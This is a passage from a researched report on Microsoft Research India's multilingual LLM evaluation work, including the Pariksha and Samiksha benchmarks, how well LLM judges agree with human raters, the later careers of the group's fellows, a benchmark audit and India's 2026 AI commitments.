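| Pairwise, cultural | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Pairwise, health and finance | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Direct, cultural | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Direct, health and finance | 0.49 | 0.37 |

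When comparing two answers on health or finance, GPT-4 agreed with the workers almost as well as they agreed with each other. Its tendency to give high scores probably matters less in comparisons, because it benefits both answers. Direct assessment leaves the judge to decide what counts as good, and the workers found it harder too, partly because they had to look up facts online.

Watts and colleagues also compared how people and GPT-4 ranked the models. Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of models two rankings put in the same order, was 0.76 for pairwise comparison and 0.65 for direct assessment. These values mean that the rankings agreed on the order of about 88% and 82% of model pairs, respectively. A judge that is often wrong about single answers can therefore still rank models fairly well.

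GPT-4 was bad at detecting invented facts. When the workers had found them in both answers, GPT-4 still chose a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for people. It had done much better in METAL, probably because it could check a summary against the article. GPT-4 also ranked itself an average of 1.4 places higher than people did, the largest increase among the 11 models compared. This fits a bias towards its own answers, although it could also reflect other differences between its preferences and the workers'.

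Karya paid ten rupees per item, and each item took about five minutes, so annotators earned about 120 rupees an hour, or roughly $1.40 at the time. The paper describes this pay as several times the Indian minimum wage, but the annotators in the 2023 study had started at $14 an hour or more. Even at Karya's rates, human judging is hard to scale. The 90,000 judgments covered only 200 questions, and at five minutes each they take about 7,500 hours.

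### Samiksha's questions

Samiksha has more than a hundred times as many questions. Microsoft Research India made this benchmark with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that promotes public involvement in AI governance. Gayatri Bhat of Karya is the paper's first author (Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, *Samiksha*), and Bali and Sitaram are the last two. A pilot on health came out in 2025 and the full results in 2026.

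The team first interviewed 14 civil society organisations that work on health, law, education or finance, seven of which already ran chatbots. The researchers used what these groups knew about people's questions to draw up eight themes for each field, such as maternal health, loans, or property and inheritance. Karya trained its workers to write questions that they would really ask, in ten Indian languages and Indian English. One worker, who could not speak freely because her gynaecologist told her mother everything, asked how to change doctors without making it awkward. Language experts then rejected questions that were vague or read like exam questions. This left 23,785 questions, with at least 500 for each language and field.

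In the pilot, workers had struggled to judge whether an answer was factually correct. In the full study, the team instead asked them whether they would trust it. Workers also ticked any problems with its content or language and rated how much knowledge of local conditions it showed. The team converted each of the four results to a score from 1 to 3 and averaged them. Samiksha's human scores therefore measure how good an answer seems to a native speaker, and a confident but wrong answer could score well.

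The team tested 17 models. People made 150,000 assessments of answers from 14 of them, and the team left out the other three because their output was too poor or inconsistent. Four open models served as LLM judges. The paper gives the number of automated evaluations as 1.6 million in one place and 1.3 million in another. Four judges would make about 1.6 million evaluations if they scored all 17 models on every question, and about 1.3 million if they scored only 14, so the lower figure may cover only the models that people also judged.

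### Where people and LLM judges diverged

The LLM judges and people disagreed most about GPT-5. The LLM judges ranked it first, while people scoring single answers (direct assessment) ranked it last, with 2.43 out of 3. Bhat and colleagues call this the "GPT-5 paradox" and suspect that LLM judges favour something in its style. But when people compared answers side by side, they ranked GPT-5 second, just behind Google's Gemma 3.

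The scoring may explain part of this. Workers took points off for each kind of problem, and they found GPT-5's answers wordy, full of jargon and short on advice that people in India could use. Unlike a side-by-side comparison, the form gave no extra credit for an answer that was more useful overall. Only 0.25 points separated the best and worst models in the human scores, so a small difference could move a model several places.

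Overall, Kendall's tau between people and LLM judges was 0.27, so they put about 64% of pairs of models in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. This is far below Pariksha's figures, but the two studies are hard to compare because Pariksha included several weak models that any judge would put at the bottom.

Human evaluators saw the biggest differences between models in local knowledge. Some models answered Bengali questions as if the user lived in Bangladesh, and recommended payment services that people in India don't use. The LLM judges were given only the question and the answer, and the researchers did not expect them to assess local relevance meaningfully, but the judges still gave high marks for it, 2.72 on average. The four judges agreed with each other 92% of the time in pairwise comparison, so adding more judges of the same kind would not have revealed the problem.

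The team then tried to align two of the judges with people by adding human ratings of answers in the same language and field to the prompt. This raised the agreement of Sarvam-M, an Indian model, with people by 80%, as measured by Kendall's tau, and GPT-5 fell from first place to sixth in its ranking. The other judge, Qwen3-235B, already agreed with people fairly well and improved only slightly. Its initial agreement may have been partly luck, since people ranked Qwen3-235B itself first, and any bias towards its own answers would have brought its ranking closer to theirs. In the 2023 study, similar examples had made no real difference to GPT-4.

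### Dividing the work between people and machines

In the 2024 Microsoft Research podcast, Sitaram said she wanted both people and LLM judges to evaluate answers, with the human judgments used to improve the LLM judges. The LLM judges would then do only the work they do well, and people, as the "ultimate authority", would do the rest. She was more cautious in *Towards Representative, Trustworthy and Scalable Multilingual, Multi-cultural Evaluation*, her slides for the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. There she advised using LLM judges sparingly, and only after comparing them with people.

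The group's results best support using LLM judges to compare pairs of answers that need little cultural knowledge. Another possible use is screening harmful text to spare workers from reading it, which is why the team used GPT-4 alone to check replies to toxic Hindi prompts in Pariksha. Bhat and colleagues recommend LLM judges for finding specific types of error and people for judging overall quality. That recommendation is less convincing because the four LLM judges disagreed with each other most about those errors of content and language.

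Other researchers have also found LLM judges unreliable across languages, though their headline numbers can mislead. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five models correct answers to the same items in several of 25 languages and asked whether the answers were right. The average kappa between languages was only about 0.3, and it was lower for low-resource languages. But because every answer was correct, kappa could be low even when a model's verdicts rarely differed. GPT-3.5-Turbo had a kappa of 0.14 on question answering although it was right 97.7% of the time, so its verdicts in two languages could differ in at most about 5% of cases. The inconsistency was more serious in mathematics, where GPT-4o was right 85% of the time and its verdicts in two languages differed in roughly one case in five.

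Newer models make better judges. In *When Languages Disagree* (Fu and Lu, 2026), GPT-4.1 judged 94.6% of proposed story endings correctly, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 92.5%. Claude's accuracy rose to 95.2% when it judged the same item in several languages and reconsidered if its verdicts conflicted. These tasks have a right answer, though, so they don't test whether a model can tell natural Tamil from stilted Tamil.

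Few researchers check LLM judges in every language they evaluate, as Sitaram asks. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used LLM judges for several languages at once or for low-resource ones. Eight had not checked the judge against anything, including three that used it on text in low-resource languages. Others had checked it in only some of their languages, in one case only in English. Ten papers relied only on GPT models. The survey draws on both of Hada's papers and on Pariksha, so it is not fully independent evidence that the judges are unreliable, but its count of missing checks is new.

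Making people the final authority works best for questions that native speakers can answer, such as whether a text sounds natural or fits local life, and less well for medicine or law. The Samiksha team showed some answers to 11 specialists from civil society groups in workshops, none of which covered law. The health specialists objected to chatbots that suggest yoga or home treatment alongside advice to see a doctor, since a frightened patient may then put off the visit. A worker without medical training could easily find such an answer helpful.

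## Up to December 2026: where the fellows went and who took up their approach

### Later careers

In early 2026, Sitaram's Microsoft Research page listed 21 interns, fellows and postdocs, 18 of whom had finished their time with her. According to the page, eight of the 18 went on to doctorates. Varun Gumma, whom it lists only as a fellow, also did, bringing the total to nine. Four others went on to master's degrees. Five of the 18 went to Carnegie Mellon University, where Sitaram earned her own doctorate. It is hard to tell how much her mentorship contributed to these outcomes. She chose whom to list on the page, and the list does not include Rishav Hada. The laboratory also selects its fellows from a large pool, and doctorates are common among fellows who never worked with her.

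Simran Khanuja, first author of GLUECoS, has stayed closest to the group's subject. She began her bachelor's thesis with Sitaram in 2019, then spent two years at Google's research laboratory in India, where she worked on MuRIL, a model for Indian languages. In 2022 she started a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, where she has moved from text to image transcreation, which means adapting a picture for people of another culture. Her first paper on it won a best paper award at EMNLP in 2024. In 2025 she was joint first author of *Towards Automatic Evaluation for Image Transcreation*, on how a program could score such adaptations. Sitaram's group was studying a similar question about LLMs as judges of text.

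The researchers who led the group's best-known papers have mostly moved further from multilingual work. Kabir Ahuja was a fellow from August 2021 to June 2023 and began his doctorate at the University of Washington that September, according to his CV (Ahuja, 2026). His later papers are mainly about other topics, such as how transformers learn grammar and whether language models can spot plot holes in stories. The exception is DialectBench, a 2024 benchmark for dialects and closely related languages, on which he was fourth of seven authors. Navin Goyal, one of his three advisers during the fellowship, co-wrote the grammar paper, so Ahuja seems to have continued his work with Goyal more than his multilingual work.

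Gumma began a doctorate at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore in August 2025. His October 2025 CV lists both Bali and Sitaram as advisers for his whole time at Microsoft, while the version from a year earlier listed only Bali for the fellowship. He is joint first author of *OffTopicEval*, which evaluates how chatbots handle off-topic requests. Hada is a senior applied scientist at Future AGI, where he works on evaluating and monitoring AI systems. Both still work on evaluation, but languages no longer seem to be their main subject.

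Ishaan Watts, Pariksha's first author, now studies how choices in a model's initial training affect its later performance. He expects to finish his master's degree at Carnegie Mellon in December 2026, according to the résumé on his site. Krithika Ramesh, a former intern and one of MEGA's authors, is a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University, where she studies privacy and what language models memorise. Sanchit Ahuja, first author of MEGAVERSE, went to Northeastern University for a doctorate.

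Sitaram was also rarely a young researcher's only mentor. Khanuja and Watts both worked with Partha Talukdar at Google after they left Microsoft, and Kabir Ahuja had been Talukdar's research assistant in 2019, before his fellowship. Graham Neubig has co-authored most of Khanuja's papers at Carnegie Mellon. Talukdar or Neubig may have influenced Khanuja's continuing interest in culture and evaluation as much as Sitaram did.

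A few people stayed at Microsoft. Pranjal Chitale, a former fellow, is now on the laboratory's engineering staff and lists evaluation methods among his interests on his Microsoft Research page. Prachi Jain, a former postdoc who co-wrote MEGA, became a senior applied scientist at the company.

Monojit Choudhury left Microsoft after nearly 15 years and became a professor at MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, which announced his appointment in *Microsoft scientist brings tech acumen and a focus on more inclusive LLMs* (2024). He had worked at the Bengaluru laboratory and Microsoft Turing, according to the University of Bonn's *Prof. Monojit Choudhury*. He still studies how models handle languages and cultures, and his research in 2025 included machine translation for healthcare in low-resource languages. His move gave the subject a senior researcher outside Microsoft, but he had helped to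 create the group's approach, so he was not a new adopter of it.

### Teaching, reuse and products

In 2023, Sitaram, Choudhury, Bali, Kabir Ahuja, Barun Patra and Vishrav Chaudhary taught a tutorial on multilingual language models at ACL, one of the main NLP conferences. They covered data collection, training, fairness, evaluation and the practical problems of deploying systems in language communities. There seems to be no public record of how many people attended or what they did with the material.

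The SUMEval (Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation) workshop the year before is better evidence of outside interest, because Neubig and Antonios Anastasopoulos, neither of them at Microsoft, organised it with members of the group. It included a shared task on predicting the scores of multilingual models, the problem LITMUS addresses. Anastasopoulos was later the last author of DialectBench, so his collaboration with Ahuja continued after the workshop.

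Other researchers cite the group's papers, and the 2026 survey of LLM judges relied on both of Hada's studies and on Pariksha. Reuse of MEGA is harder to trace because it is mostly a collection of other people's datasets with common prompts and code. A developer who reports a score on XQuAD, one of those datasets, may never have looked at MEGA. Pariksha has its own questions, and Watts dates the release of its cultural material to January 2025. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), on the health pilot for Samiksha, received an honourable mention at CHI, a conference on how people use computers.

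There is less evidence of influence on products. Sitaram states on her Microsoft Research page that her research has shipped in the Microsoft 365 Copilots, the AI assistants in the company's office software. She doesn't say which findings the product teams used or whether the answers improved in any language. The Copilots support 52 languages, but her work may have affected fewer. She is more specific about a project on misgendering, in which she and colleagues designed guardrails with native speakers of 42 languages. She reports that the guardrails can reduce misgendering without making the models perform worse, and Microsoft gave the work an internal award.

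### What most benchmarks still look like

Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, measured how far the field is from the kind of testing the group recommends. Manan Uppadhyay was a research fellow, and Sitaram is again last author. The team split 51 recent benchmarks into 242 datasets in 219 languages. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 extracted the details of each dataset from the published papers, and people checked the results. The team found the benchmarks through literature searches, leaderboards and repositories, so the percentages depend partly on which benchmarks it picked.

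Each entry in the audit is one dataset in one language, so a test in 15 languages counts as 15 entries. Translations from English make up 56% of the entries, original writing in the language 36%, and partial adaptations 8%. The count by dataset looks better, with 35% translated from English and 53% original. The counts differ because translated datasets usually cover more languages, since translating a finished test into another language is much easier than finding people to write a new one.

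Few low-resource languages have tests for more than a handful of skills. The ten languages with the most data have tests for a median of 14 of the audit's 15 task types, while the 160 languages in the three lowest resource classes typically have tests for one to three, often translation or sentiment analysis.

There are very few safety tests for low-resource languages. In the lowest-resource class, they make up 1% of 178 entries, or about two. The paper puts the total for all languages at roughly 25, which looks too low because 7% of the 360 entries for the ten best-supplied languages already comes to 25. Even if the total is several times higher, developers cannot tell from these tests whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English would also refuse it in most low-resource languages.

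Uppadhyay and colleagues also read the reports that accompanied 23 model releases between 2024 and 2026. Eight gave no multilingual results, and only three described any test for contamination. Four reported safety tests in languages other than English: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Command A and Tiny Aya. Developers who reported multilingual results almost never followed the group's central recommendation, which was to use tests that native speakers had written about their own culture.

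The audit gives developers a practical reason to want new questions. To look for contamination, the team had a large model write nine paraphrases of each test item, then checked whether seven open models did better on the originals. They found signs of memorisation in 68% of model-language combinations for PAWS-X, one of MEGA's datasets, but in less than 2% for three newer datasets, MILU, INCLUDE and Global MMLU. The test would flag about 5% of clean combinations by chance, so it shows no sign of contamination in the newer datasets. It is probably weaker in low-resource languages, where the paraphrases are likely to be worse. New questions may also leak into training data as they age.

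Datasets for sub-Saharan Africa have the highest share of original writing, largely because of projects that focus on African languages. The paper counts IrokoBench as original, although it is a human translation of English tests. Some contributors to these projects have links to the Bengaluru laboratory. Shruti Rijhwani, the former fellow who led the 2017 study of code-mixing on Twitter, co-wrote MasakhaNER, a test of finding names in African-language text. Millicent Ochieng, who presented MEGA with Kabir Ahuja, co-wrote IrokoBench. Each paper has more than 20 authors, so crediting the laboratory with either would be an exaggeration.

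### Governments and civil society

In February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit, leading AI companies publicly promised something close to what Sitaram had been asking for. Under the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, companies would voluntarily publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and strengthen testing in underrepresented languages and cultural contexts (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The testing commitment involves working with governments and local organisations on datasets, benchmarks and expertise, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*. Telecomlive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and four Indian companies as signatories.

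Sitaram may have contributed indirectly to the commitments. She was on the programme committee of the summit's research symposium, and a year earlier she had given invited talks to the International Network of Safety Institutes and at a UNESCO meeting on language technology. But no public source seems to connect her with the wording of the commitments. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, names no research group and gives no deadline or standard for judging whether a company has complied.

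Microsoft's statement for the summit, *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide*, presents the group's Samiksha project as a way to find failures that English-first tests miss. Brad Smith, the company's president, and Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, wrote the statement, so the project has attention at the top of Microsoft, though the company is also promoting its own research.

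Smith and Crampton also announced that Microsoft was helping to extend AILuminate, a safety benchmark, beyond English. The pilot has 7,000 prompts with text and images for Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Japanese and Korean, and its makers build on local contexts instead of relying on translation. This could partly fill the gap in safety testing, but none of the five languages is among those with the least available text.

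The clearest policy use of the group's work by outsiders is an article in the online publication Tech Policy Press. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), who come from civil society organisations and universities, argue that the New Delhi commitments could become a box-ticking exercise. To show how weak existing tests are, they cite a Microsoft Research "mapping" of multilingual evaluation. This was probably an earlier version of the audit, which came out as a paper later in the year. They also use Samiksha's method as an example of how to involve community health workers, who know the words people use and what stops them from getting health information.

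### IndQA and Voice of India

Some projects that resemble the group's work probably arose independently. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a benchmark of 2,278 questions on Indian culture and everyday life in 12 languages, including Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The 261 Indian experts who worked on it include a chess grandmaster and several poets. Each question has an ideal answer and a list of criteria worth different numbers of points, and an LLM judge checks which criteria a model's answer meets.

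The criteria give the judge the local knowledge that Samiksha's LLM judges lacked. But OpenAI doesn't report how often its judge agrees with people, the check Sitaram considers essential. OpenAI also kept only questions that most of its strongest models had failed, so low scores are partly a result of that selection.

The announcement does not mention Sitaram's group, and the dates make it unlikely that Samiksha influenced the questions. OpenAI tested them mainly on models older than GPT-5, which it released in August 2025, and the Samiksha pilot came out that September. OpenAI's team could have read Pariksha, but there is no evidence that it shaped their design.

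The same caution applies to Voice of India, a platform for testing AI systems under Indian conditions. Rediff's *AI4Bharat And Josh Talks AI Launch Voice Of India* (2026) reports that it launched in August 2026. It covers speech, chatbots, document processing, safety and Indian legal reasoning. AI4Bharat is a research group at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. If there was influence between that institute and Microsoft, some of it went from the institute to Microsoft, since Gumma and Chitale both studied there and worked on the translation system IndicTrans2 before they became fellows.

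### Independence from Microsoft

Bhatia and colleagues also call for evaluation "at arm's length from AI labs and tech companies". Sitaram's group cannot meet that condition because its members work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot and has invested heavily in OpenAI. The group compares OpenAI's models with competing ones.

There is no sign that the researchers have favoured Microsoft or OpenAI. In Samiksha, people scoring single answers ranked GPT-5 last, and the group published the result. Uppadhyay and colleagues name GPT among the models with little published evidence of multilingual testing, and none of the four releases they credit with multilingual safety tests came from either company. The papers describe the methods in detail, and outsiders can reuse the cultural material from Pariksha. Karya's workers, who are not Microsoft employees, made the human judgments in Pariksha and Samiksha.

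The group is open about its finished studies, but that doesn't determine what it chooses to study or what Microsoft would let it publish about Microsoft's own products. If Copilot had done badly on a test in Odia, for example, outsiders might never hear of it. Sitaram's page gives no scores for Copilot in any of its 52 languages. Bhatia and colleagues want companies that test their own models to publish detailed results regularly and to tell the communities they consulted what has improved.

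The outside partners, Karya and the civil society organisations, brought knowledge that Microsoft lacked, and they make it harder to design a test around the company's interests. But they are collaborators on a joint project, with no evident power to make Microsoft release an unwelcome result. Bhatia and colleagues object to companies selecting their own evaluators, and a milder form of that objection applies here.

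Publishing the questions also has a drawback, because anyone can then train a model on them. An outside body could keep some questions secret and use them to test every company's models, including Microsoft's. Rediff describes Voice of India as independent, and it is at least outside the large AI companies. But researchers at IIT Madras build their own language models, so the platform would need someone else to test those.
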